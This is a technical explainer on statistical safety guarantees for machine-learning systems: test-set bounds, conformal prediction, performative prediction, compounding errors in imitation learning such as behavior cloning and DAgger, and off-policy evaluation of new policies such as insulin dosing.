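A one-shot predictor can have a safety guarantee even if nobody understands how it works. The guarantee comes from counting the predictor's errors on a sample of test cases, a method that applies to a neural network as well as to a simple formula. But the guarantee depends on strong assumptions about where the cases come from and what happens after each prediction.

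### What a test set can prove

Suppose that a hospital tests an X-ray program on n images that the developers didn't use to build it, and that the images are i.i.d. draws from the same source as its future patients. The program gets some fraction of them wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because the sample may have been an easy one. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the test understates the error rate by t or more:

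P(true error rate ≥ test error rate + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 20 / (2n)), which is 0.012 for 10,000 images. If the program mislabelled 4% of them, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5.2%. This margin doesn't depend on the program, the disease or the kind of image. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

The margin is too small if the developers also used the test images to choose the program. If they compared 100 versions on the same 10,000 images and kept the best, its score is partly luck. A margin that covers all 100 versions at once is about 1.9 points.

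Hoeffding's inequality gives a weak bound when failures are rare. If a program has no failures in 3,000 cases, the inequality shows only that its failure rate is below 2.2%. A direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. A program that failed once per thousand cases on average would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 3,000 cases without a failure put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, n cases without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a developer needs three million cases without a failure.

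### Conformal prediction

An error rate describes a predictor's performance over many cases. Conformal prediction instead gives a range of answers for each case, with a guarantee on how often the range contains the right one. Suppose that a program estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside 99 X-rays with known bone ages that played no part in training.
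2. Run the program on each one and record the size of its error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 11 months.
4. For each new child, report the program's estimate plus or minus 11 months.

The range has at least a 90% probability of containing the true bone age. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof by symmetry. The new child's error and the 99 recorded errors all come from the same source, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error.

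With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the rule is to take the error with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Then

P(the range contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

If k is larger than n, the range has to include every possible answer, so a useful guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 calibration cases. The proof works for any predictor, but a bad one produces wider ranges. The cases must be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. This is a slightly weaker condition than independence.

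The 90% is an average over children, and coverage may differ widely between groups. For example, it could be 95% for the oldest four-fifths of patients and 70% for the youngest fifth. The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, but a hospital may calibrate only once. With 99 calibration cases, about one set in twenty gives a true coverage below 85%.

### Four assumptions that fail when a system acts in sequence

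These results limit a predictor's harm only if the cases are independent and come from a fixed source, each error harms only the case it concerns, and the test itself is harmless.

An agent changes the source of its cases when it changes its policy. Suppose a program predicts whether an insulin dose will be safe, and is wrong 1% of the time when glucose is high and 20% when it is low. Under a cautious policy, glucose is low in 5% of cases, so the overall error rate is 1.95%, and a test on 10,000 of these cases would have put it below about 3.2%. Under a more aggressive policy, glucose is low in 40% of cases and the error rate is 8.6%, although neither the program nor the patients' physiology has changed.

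Successive steps of one run are not independent either. Suppose 10,000 glucose readings come from 20 patients. In the extreme case, the program is either right about all of a patient's readings or wrong about all of them, so the test contains only 20 independent cases and Hoeffding's margin is 27 points instead of 1.2. The usual remedy is to treat a whole run as one case. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) does this for teams of robots, whose errors during a mission depend on one another. It gives each mission one score for each class of robot and calibrates across missions. This restores independence, but a mission with thousands of steps then provides only one case per class.

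If a mislabelled X-ray harms at most one patient, an error rate of 0.1% limits the expected harm from a million X-rays to 1,000 patients. An agent's error can lead to situations where more errors are likely, or to a crash that no later action can undo, so the agent's error rate doesn't limit the harm in the same way.

Finally, the hospital can test its X-ray program on archived images, where a wrong answer harms nobody. By contrast, an insulin policy that fails 1% of the time would give about 30 dangerous doses if it were tested on 3,000 cases on the ward.

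### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Some predictors change the source of their cases because people act on the predictions. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Let θ stand for a model's adjustable weights and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying that model. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. When it varies, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is stable if no other model has a lower average error on the data that results from the first model's deployment, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is tested on the data that results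 from its own deployment.

One of their examples shows how the two differ. The model forecasts an outcome for a group of people as 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the group's natural tendency and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. (For a second group, all the signs after 0.5 are reversed.) If μ and ε are both 0.2, the probability is 70% without a forecast's influence. A forecast of 70% raises it to 74%. Retraining then raises the forecast to 74%, which raises the probability to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the probability both settle at 75%.

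The optimal model, however, forecasts 83%, although the true probability given that forecast is only 77%. The exaggerated forecast makes people's behavior more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. A developer who judged models only by their error after deployment would prefer this model, even though it misstates the probability and influences people more.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

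ε < γ/β

In this general result, ε is the most the data distribution can move per unit change in the weights. β and γ describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. γ is the loss's minimum curvature, so when γ is high, the loss rises quickly as the weights move away from their best values. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

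If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose that drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast probability of a jam is at least 50%, and crowd onto it otherwise. A forecast of a jam clears the road, retraining on the clear road gives a forecast of no jam, and the road fills up again, so the cycle repeats. Even when the forecast has very little influence on the outcome, retraining can fail to converge if the loss has no minimum curvature. A neural network's loss generally lacks this curvature as a function of the weights, so the theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

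Convergence does not always require weak influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves convergence under strong influence for some models whose predictions affect outcomes linearly. The proof requires that part of the outcome, possibly a small part, be independent of the model and that the updates be suitably normalized or regularized.

Crime forecasting can create a feedback loop of this kind when police use it to direct patrols. Perdomo and colleagues note that the patrols may deter crime, which makes a high forecast look wrong. But patrols also make the forecast look correct by finding offences that would otherwise go unrecorded.

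Suppose that two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, that the police record only what patrols see, and that patrols see 20 offences a month in total, however the force divides them between the districts. By chance, the first month's records show 11 offences in district A and 9 in district B. If the force divides its patrols in that proportion, it will record 11 and 9 every month after that. The forecasts would show no error when tested on fresh police records, although they are wrong about where crime occurs. A split of 15 and 5 would have persisted in the same way. For a squared-error loss, ε and γ/β both equal 1 here, so the convergence condition just fails and every split is stable.

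Conformal prediction can still work when predictions influence people, but it needs more data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) measures this influence by L, an upper bound on how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. If L is below 1, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy at the stable model grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires about 4 times as many cases as L = 0, and L = 0.9 about 100 times as many. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the promised coverage in every such environment and ranges that rule anything out.

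In the lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants' credit scores. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a loan changes the probability of default by 20 percentage points, L is 0.2 and the bank needs about 1.6 times as much data. But to know L in advance, the bank has to know how borrowers would respond to loans it has not yet made.

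### When the agent chooses its own cases

A protein engineer may train a model on proteins measured in a laboratory, then use it to choose the next protein to make. The engineer picks proteins that the model rates highly, including some that it overrates, so the model's errors on the measured proteins are a poor guide to its errors on the chosen ones. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the measured proteins that the design procedure would be more likely to choose. They assume that the relation between a protein and its quality stays fixed, and their proof covers one round of design.

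The weights depend on what the model would have chosen if its training data had been slightly different, so the direct method trains a new model for every combination of a left-out protein and a possible answer. With the 96 measured proteins and 111 possible answers in the experiments, that means training 10,767 models. For two common types of model, a shortcut reduces the number to 97.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to any number of rounds and to any data distribution with a probability density. The exact calculation requires the probability of every order in which the cases might have arrived. With 20 calibration cases and one new case, there are 21!, or about 5 × 10¹⁹, such orders, and usually nobody knows their probabilities.

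The method's practical version again assumes a fixed relation between input and answer, and it requires the agent's own selection probabilities. It considers only the last few rounds to save computation. In simulated protein design it kept the promised coverage for ten rounds while older methods fell short, but some of its ranges were infinitely wide. It would be harder to use for insulin, because a protein designer chooses the whole next input, whereas a dosing agent chooses only the dose, and the patient's glucose depends on dynamics that the agent doesn't know.

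*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weights to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one whose risk is already acceptable. The method limits how much more likely any action can become. With a limit of 5, an action that the old policy takes 1% of the time is capped at 5%, even if the new policy would take it 30% of the time. The method then rescales the resulting values so that they add up to 1. It raises the limit as long as the old policy's data, once reweighted, show an acceptable risk. In a simulated sequence-design task, the method kept the share of unusable designs close to the level the user had chosen, whereas without it the share soon exceeded 80%.

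The guarantee holds on average over situations, and it assumes that the mix of situations doesn't change, as in a contextual bandit. The proof also uses exact weights that require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

### Robots among people who react

A self-driving car can use conformal prediction to put a safety radius around each pedestrian's predicted path. But the radius affects how the car drives, which affects how people walk and therefore the prediction errors used to set the radius. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a radius large enough to be safe and reduce it gradually. After each batch of runs, they calculate the radius that would have been enough and add a margin for how people might react to the car's new plan.

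In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the target was to keep 90% of the pedestrian's paths within the radius. Recalibrating without the added margin made the share fall to nearly zero in the early batches before it recovered. With the margin, it stayed on target. In a simulation with drones, the radius started at 8 metres. Based on the first batch, 1.31 metres seemed enough, but the method reduced the radius only to 3.82 metres at first and reached 1.02 metres after five updates. Recalibrating without the margin caused no collisions here, because the other drones had learned to avoid everyone and hardly changed their behavior.

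The proof requires a known limit on how strongly people respond to the car, and that limit depends on the length of the run. Each policy change also requires new runs, 1,000 per batch in the car simulation. To allow for an unlucky batch, the method uses Hoeffding's margin and takes the 939th smallest of the 1,000 errors instead of about the 900th. Each batch still has up to a 5% chance of giving too small a radius. Over 20 batches those chances can add up to 100%, so the proof doesn't guarantee that all 20 radii are large enough.

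Other methods make different assumptions. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) applies the theory of performative prediction to robots. It proves that repeated calibration settles if the product of two sensitivities is below 1, but the guarantee applies only to the final behavior. Huang and colleagues simulate how a crowd would react to the robot's plan and recalibrate before the robot moves, so their guarantee depends on how realistic the simulated people are. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the safety margin as the robot moves. The robot fell slightly short of its 99% safety target, which the researchers attribute to errors in the network's estimates.

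### Shifts from outside

One-shot predictors lose their guarantees too. The pneumonia classifier lost accuracy on images from other countries, although its predictions had no effect on those images. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density and road visibility among the factors that can shift the data robots use to predict the movements of others. A deliberate attack can do more damage. If a program misreads one image in a thousand, an attacker who can find or construct images it misreads can make it fail every time.

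One-shot prediction and acting in sequence therefore differ partly in degree. Mahrous and Di Pietro use a bound that applies to any shift between the calibration data and the new data, whatever caused it. Under this bound, coverage falls by at most the largest change in the probability of any event. If no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points, a 90% guarantee still gives at least 85% coverage.

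An agent's own shifts are easier to deal with in one respect, because the agent can calculate how a new policy will change its action probabilities, as conformal policy control requires. A hospital can't calculate in advance what a new scanner will do to its X-rays, but it can measure the effect before anyone relies on the program. It could estimate the program's error rate to within about 3.9 percentage points by labelling 1,000 new images, and that estimate would hold until something else changed. The hospital can directly measure how an insulin policy changes the situations that arise only by using the policy on patients, and it has to do so again whenever the policy changes.

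## Why can small errors grow over many steps?

Suppose an agent chooses correctly on 99.9% of steps in tests. That figure alone doesn't determine how often the agent completes a long task, because errors may be isolated, occur in clusters, or lead the agent into situations where it makes more errors.

### When errors are independent

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the run, the chance of success over T steps is p to the power T. With p = 0.999, the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks, 37% of 1,000-step tasks and almost no 10,000-step tasks.

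The same formula gives the longest task that the agent can complete with a chosen probability s:

T = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.999, it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, a 90% chance of completing 105, and a 99% chance of completing only 10. To complete the 693-step task 99% of the time, it would have to reduce its error rate from one step in 1,000 to about one in 69,000.

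Real errors may be less damaging than this. If the agent failed on every step of one run in 1,000 and made no errors in the others, its error rate per step would still be 0.1%, but it would complete 99.9% of its tasks, however long they were. Many errors also do no lasting harm, as when a driver drifts a few centimetres and steers back. But an error can also make the next one more likely, which can do much more harm than isolated errors would.

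### When an error changes what comes next

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to train a policy from an expert. A developer records the states the expert met and the actions the expert took, then uses supervised learning to copy those actions. Suppose that the resulting policy, the learner, disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 on each step. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

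J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. If the learner and the expert start from the same state, and chance events turn out the same way for both, they pass through the same states until the learner first takes a different action. The chance of a disagreement averages ε per step, so the chance that they have disagreed by any given step is at most Tε. After the first disagreement, the learner's cost can exceed the expert's by at most 1 per step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε on each step, and at most T²ε over all T steps.

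The number of extra mistakes depends on whether the learner recovers from an error. Suppose the chance of an error at each step, ε, is 0.001 and the run has T = 100 steps. If errors are isolated, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calculates the average number of mistakes for a learner that never recovers from its first error. That error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and all T − t + 1 steps from step t onward are mistakes. Summing over t gives an average of 4.9 mistakes.

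| Steps in the run | Isolated errors | Each error costs five steps | No recovery | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 368 | 1,000 |

About 90% of the 100-step runs contain no mistake. In the others, the learner cannot recover and is lost for 51 steps on average. The average across all runs reaches the bound of 10 lost steps if all the disagreements fall on the first step, because the learner then goes wrong in 10% of runs and loses all 100 steps in each.

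A test on held-out recordings of the expert would give the same 0.1% error rate in every column of the table. Those recordings contain few of the states that the learner reaches after a mistake. If the developer had only such a test and the T²ε bound, they would have to show that ε is below one in a million to guarantee less than one unit of extra cost over 1,000 steps. By the rule of three, that would take about three million error-free test cases.

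### DAgger: training on the learner's own states

An expert can instead supply the correct actions for the states that the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that does this:

1. Record the expert performing the task and train a policy to copy the recorded actions.
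2. Run the trained policy and record the states it visits, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in irrelevant states.

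The guarantee measures ε in the states that the learner itself visits. It also uses a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare policies that switch from the learner to the expert at different steps. Delaying the switch by one step adds at most u times the chance that the learner and expert disagree on that step. Moving the switch from the start of the run to the end takes T such delays, which together add at most uTε.

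The value of u depends on the task. If an expert driver can correct any steering error within five steps, u is at most 5, and with ε = 0.001 the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 0.5. If a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. If the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

DAgger finds a policy that nearly meets this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The ε in its guarantee is the lowest average error any single available policy could achieve on all the states gathered during training, so ε stays high if no available policy can copy the expert well on those states.

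Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The program made steering decisions five times a second from a small image of the screen, and the game put the kart back on the track after a fall. With behavior cloning, more laps of expert driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover. With one lap of new data per round, DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which chooses at random among several policies, still had about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

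In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario was right against one. He often got stuck there, and more expert data didn't help. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, DAgger's policy travelled an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,250 units long. The average rose to 3,030 when the expert controlled some of the steps, with its share halving each round. This was possibly because Mario spent less time stuck and the data were more varied.

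The improvement was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read a word one letter at a time and used its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and training with DAgger gave 85.5%. Only a small part of the program's input depended on its earlier answers.

DAgger collects data by running policies that still make mistakes. Those mistakes are harmless in a racing game, but on a road or in a hospital ward the early rounds could cause the accidents that the training is meant to prevent. Letting an expert control some of the steps reduces that risk but does not remove it.

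### Is the quadratic growth unavoidable?

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues later bounded the learner's loss in terms of N, the number of recorded runs from the expert. They proved that in the worst case the loss is at least proportional to ST²/N, where S is the number of states. This holds for every learning method, even those that can query the expert during training, as DAgger does. Some states never come up in the N runs, so the learner doesn't know what the expert would do there or where its own actions would lead.

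Knowing the environment's dynamics helps, because the learner can then plan its way back after a mistake. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proved that error then grows as T^1.5 at best, instead of T². Ignoring constants, that is a tenfold reduction for a run of 100 steps.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic growth even without this knowledge. The learner minimizes the log loss, which for each recorded action is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave it. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. Suppose that the learner chooses from a set of M policies, and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected total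 reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R ln(2M/δ) / N

The number of steps, T, doesn't appear in this formula, but if each step can bring a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. For example, with 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 5%, the shortfall is at most 0.85 over 100 steps and 8.5 over 1,000 steps, which is 0.85% of the maximum reward in both cases.

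The proof is based on counting runs that contain a disagreement, rather than individual steps. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both pass through the same states, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. If the learner agrees with the expert at every step in nearly all of the expert's runs, it will also do so in nearly all of its own. A run with a disagreement can be worse than the expert's by at most R.

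The older calculation combines two worst cases that cannot occur together under these conditions. For a given number of recorded runs, the error rate per step is highest when the disagreements are concentrated in a few bad runs. But a given error rate does the most harm when each disagreement ruins a different run.

The result has three main conditions:

- The set of policies must include the expert's own.
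- The expert must always take the same action in the same situation.
- The policy must use the same adjustable weights at every step, as a neural network normally does. With separate weights for each step, ln M grows with T and the quadratic growth returns.

The last condition explains why the result is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which applies when the expert may follow a different rule at each step. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recorded runs needed can still grow as T² in the worst case. If the closest available policy disagrees with the expert on some fraction of steps, the resulting loss can also grow quadratically.

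Foster and colleagues tested the theory on Walker2d, in which a simulated figure walks, and Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. Both tasks stay equally difficult as they get longer. The learner had the same network design as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. They varied the length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was always 1. The learner's shortfall hardly changed with length in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

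The shortfall did grow with length when longer tasks were also more complex. It grew when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and it grew mildly when a car had to avoid obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the more complicated policy that a longer task requires.

Many practical systems don't meet the first condition. A robot's cameras may show less than its human operator can see, so no policy using the camera images can copy the operator exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied imitation in tasks with hidden information and found that the loss from behavior cloning depended strongly on task length, while DAgger's depended on it less. Together with the results of Foster and colleagues, this suggests that compounding errors may come more from the learner's inability to represent the expert's policy than from a shortage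 of data. If so, recording more demonstrations won't be enough to fix them.

### When actions are continuous

Every bound so far depends on how often the learner's action equals the expert's. This works for moves in a game, but a learner that copies a steering angle will almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average size of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. The earlier bounds then guarantee nothing, and the developer has to work out how a small difference in angle develops over time.

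When a learner imitates an expert, its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system. In a stable system, the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some such systems, the learner's error over T steps of use is at least about 1.05^T times the lowest error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is 131. The proof applies to every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, provided that the resulting policy is smooth, reacts only to the present state, and is either deterministic or adds the same random noise in every state.

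The construction uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. In the region where the worlds differ, the sideways position stays at zero in the demonstrations, so the demonstrations look the same in both worlds. The learner therefore cannot tell from them how to react to a sideways error.

Suppose the learner copies the demonstrated actions and reacts to a sideways error with strength a. For one choice of the construction's constants, each step multiplies the error by 1.5 + a in the first world and by a − 0.875 in the second. The error shrinks in the first world only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of a works in both worlds, and the best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the error grow by about 19% per step in either one.

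Both worlds would stay stable without any action, but in the first, stability depends on a link between the sideways position and the other part of the state. The expert's actions cancel this link, so a learner that copies them removes the system's natural correction without having learned the expert's replacement for it.

In a simulation of such a system, as training went on, an ordinary cloned policy made larger errors during use, even as its error on held-out expert data fell. A developer who watched only the held-out error would have concluded that the policy was improving. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the uncontrolled system corrected itself.

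If the system is unstable without control, the error can double at every step, so an initial error of 0.001 can grow to about 1 after ten steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid this growth, whatever kind of policy it produces. The proof requires the number of state dimensions to grow slowly with the length of the run.

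For stable systems, they identify several ways round the problem:

- **Action chunking.** The policy chooses a sequence of actions and carries it out without looking at the state again until the end. In the simulation, chunks of four or eight actions prevented the exponential growth, because the system settled down by itself during each chunk.
- **Diffusion policies.** The policy starts from random noise and refines it in stages into an action, so the randomness in its actions can depend on the state. These policies did better than ordinary cloning in the simulation, and adding chunking improved them further.
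- **Well-spread expert data.** If the demonstrations vary enough to cover the states around the expert's usual path, simple behavior cloning has a bound without exponential growth. This also works for systems that are unstable without control, as long as the expert stabilizes them. Adding random noise to the expert's actions is one way to get such data.

State-dependent randomness can turn frequent moderate errors into rare large ones. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a system in which an error grows by a fixed factor at each step and the learner doesn't know which of two opposite corrections is right. If it picks one at random each time, it has an even chance of removing the error. If the uncontrolled error grows by 10% per step, each wrong guess multiplies it by 2.2. After ten steps, the error is gone in 99.9% of runs, but in about one run in 1,000 it is more than 2,600 times its original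 size. Whether random guessing is an improvement depends on how much harm the rare large error does.

Researchers still disagree about why action chunking works. One common explanation is that a robot that chooses 8 actions at a time makes fewer decisions, so its errors have fewer chances to compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested this with "delayed" policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an earlier state. These policies performed about as well as chunked ones, so fewer decisions cannot be the whole explanation. The paper proves that predicting the expert's actions from past states can itself reduce compounding. But acting on old information is a safety risk, because the robot is slower to respond to something new, such as a person stepping in front of it.

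*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the spread of cloning errors also depends on the gains of the robot's low-level controller, which set how strongly the motors correct a deviation from the target position.

### Errors in a learned model of the environment

An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment faces the same problem. Developers train the model to imitate recorded transitions from one state to the next. If it predicts a state that the real system would not have reached, its later predictions start from that error.

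The result that bounds this effect is called the simulation lemma. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove a version for discounted returns. Let V be a policy's expected return and r the largest possible reward per step. Then

|V(real) − V(model)| ≤ √2 r√m / (1 − γ)² + 2√2 r√d / (1 − γ)²

Here m is the model's average one-step error on the recorded data, and d is the largest difference, in any state, between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

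Suppose r is 1, √m is 0.0001, and the policy is the one that collected the data, so d is zero. With γ = 0.99, the model's estimate of the return is off by at most 1.4, when the largest possible return is 100. With γ = 0.999 and the same one-step accuracy, the estimate is off by at most 141, when the largest possible return is 1,000. Making the horizon ten times as long therefore raises the possible error from 1.4% to 14% of the largest possible return.

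Training the model on whole patterns of behavior can reduce this growth. Xu and colleagues use adversarial training, in which they train a second network to distinguish the model's transitions from real ones and train the model to make that distinction harder. If the model's overall distribution of states, actions and next states closely matches the real one, the error due to the model grows only in proportion to the horizon. On three simulated walking and running tasks, with 20 recorded runs each, adversarial training estimated the return more accurately than one-step training.

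Adversarial training doesn't remove the quadratic growth in the term containing d. A planner usually searches for a policy better than the one that collected the data, and the further the new policy departs from the old one, the weaker the bound's guarantee. Training the policy partly to copy doctors' doses, as Wang and colleagues did for insulin, tends to keep d small, but it also limits how much the policy can improve on the doctors.

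## Can a policy be shown safe before it is used?

Unlike a new program for labelling X-rays, a new insulin policy can't be tested directly on stored data, because the stored glucose readings resulted from the old doses. Off-policy evaluation means trying to estimate, from data gathered under one policy, how another would perform.

### Reweighting recorded runs

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Let π be the new policy and b the policy that gathered the data. The weight of a run of T steps is a product of probability ratios:

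w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the evaluator needs to know only the two policies. To get the estimate, the evaluator multiplies each run's return by its weight and averages the results. If b has some chance of taking every action that π might take, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many datasets.

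This works well for a single decision. If 10,000 patients received one of two treatments at random, about 5,000 of them received the one the new policy would have chosen. The estimate counts each of those patients twice and leaves out the rest. Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that companies already evaluate contextual bandits this way.

The method becomes unreliable over many steps. If the data come from 20 random choices between two actions, only one run in 1,048,576 matches a fixed 20-step plan on average. With 10,000 recorded runs, there is a 99% chance that none matches, and the estimate is then zero however good the plan is. If one run does match, its return is weighted by 1,048,576 and averaged over all 10,000 runs, so the estimate is about 105 times that return. These errors balance out over many datasets, but an evaluator normally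 has a single dataset.

If C is the largest ratio at any single step, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy can grow as C to the power T, where T is the number of steps in a run. Even with C = 1.1, this factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and nearly 14,000 for 100. Importance sampling therefore suits only short runs or new policies that are very close to the old one. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) belongs to a line of work that evaluates only policies "adjacent" to current practice because of this limit. The alternative is a long experiment, and in some online advertising experiments users' behavior took months to settle.

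*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses each policy's data to help evaluate the other, with the aim of comparing the two more precisely. In one example, the first policy always takes a fixed action, and the second takes the same action with probability 1 − ε. A run of T steps recorded under the first policy has a weight of (1 − ε)^T for evaluating the second. With ε = 0.1, the weight is 0.12 after 20 steps and 0.00003 after 100, and the method does no better than comparing the two policies' average results.

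### Getting more from the same data

An evaluator can instead fit a model of the environment to the data and calculate the new policy's value in the model. The result varies less from one dataset to another, but it is wrong if the model is wrong, and the data generally don't reveal by how much. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their estimate for a run works backwards from the last step:

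Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions of the state value and action value, and ρₜ is the probability ratio for step t. The ratio multiplies only the model's error, which is 0.03 if the model predicted a return of 0.80 and the run produced 0.83. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as the evaluator fits the model on separate data.

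A perfect model does not remove the noise, because rewards and transitions can be random. In the 20-step example, suppose the model is exactly right but the last reward varies randomly around its mean. With 10,000 runs, that reward alone gives the estimate a typical error about ten times the reward's own variation. Jiang and Li prove that when the evaluator cannot assume the Markov property, no unbiased method can be more accurate than theirs is with a perfect model.

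Evaluating a plan is much easier when the Markov property holds. If all 20 choices take place in the same state, the 10,000 runs contain about 100,000 observations of each action. Jiang and Xie point out that this is plenty to evaluate any plan, since what happened earlier in the run makes no difference. Importance sampling fails only because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case.

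*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) evaluates a new policy on data from an old one by weighting states instead of whole runs. In its example, an agent moves around a circle of states. The old policy usually goes clockwise and the new one usually goes counterclockwise, with the same probability. Both visit every state equally often in the long run, so the evaluator needs only the new policy's probability of the current action divided by the old policy's. If each policy goes its usual way 90% of the time, that ratio is never above 9, while the weight of a 20-step run could reach 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹.

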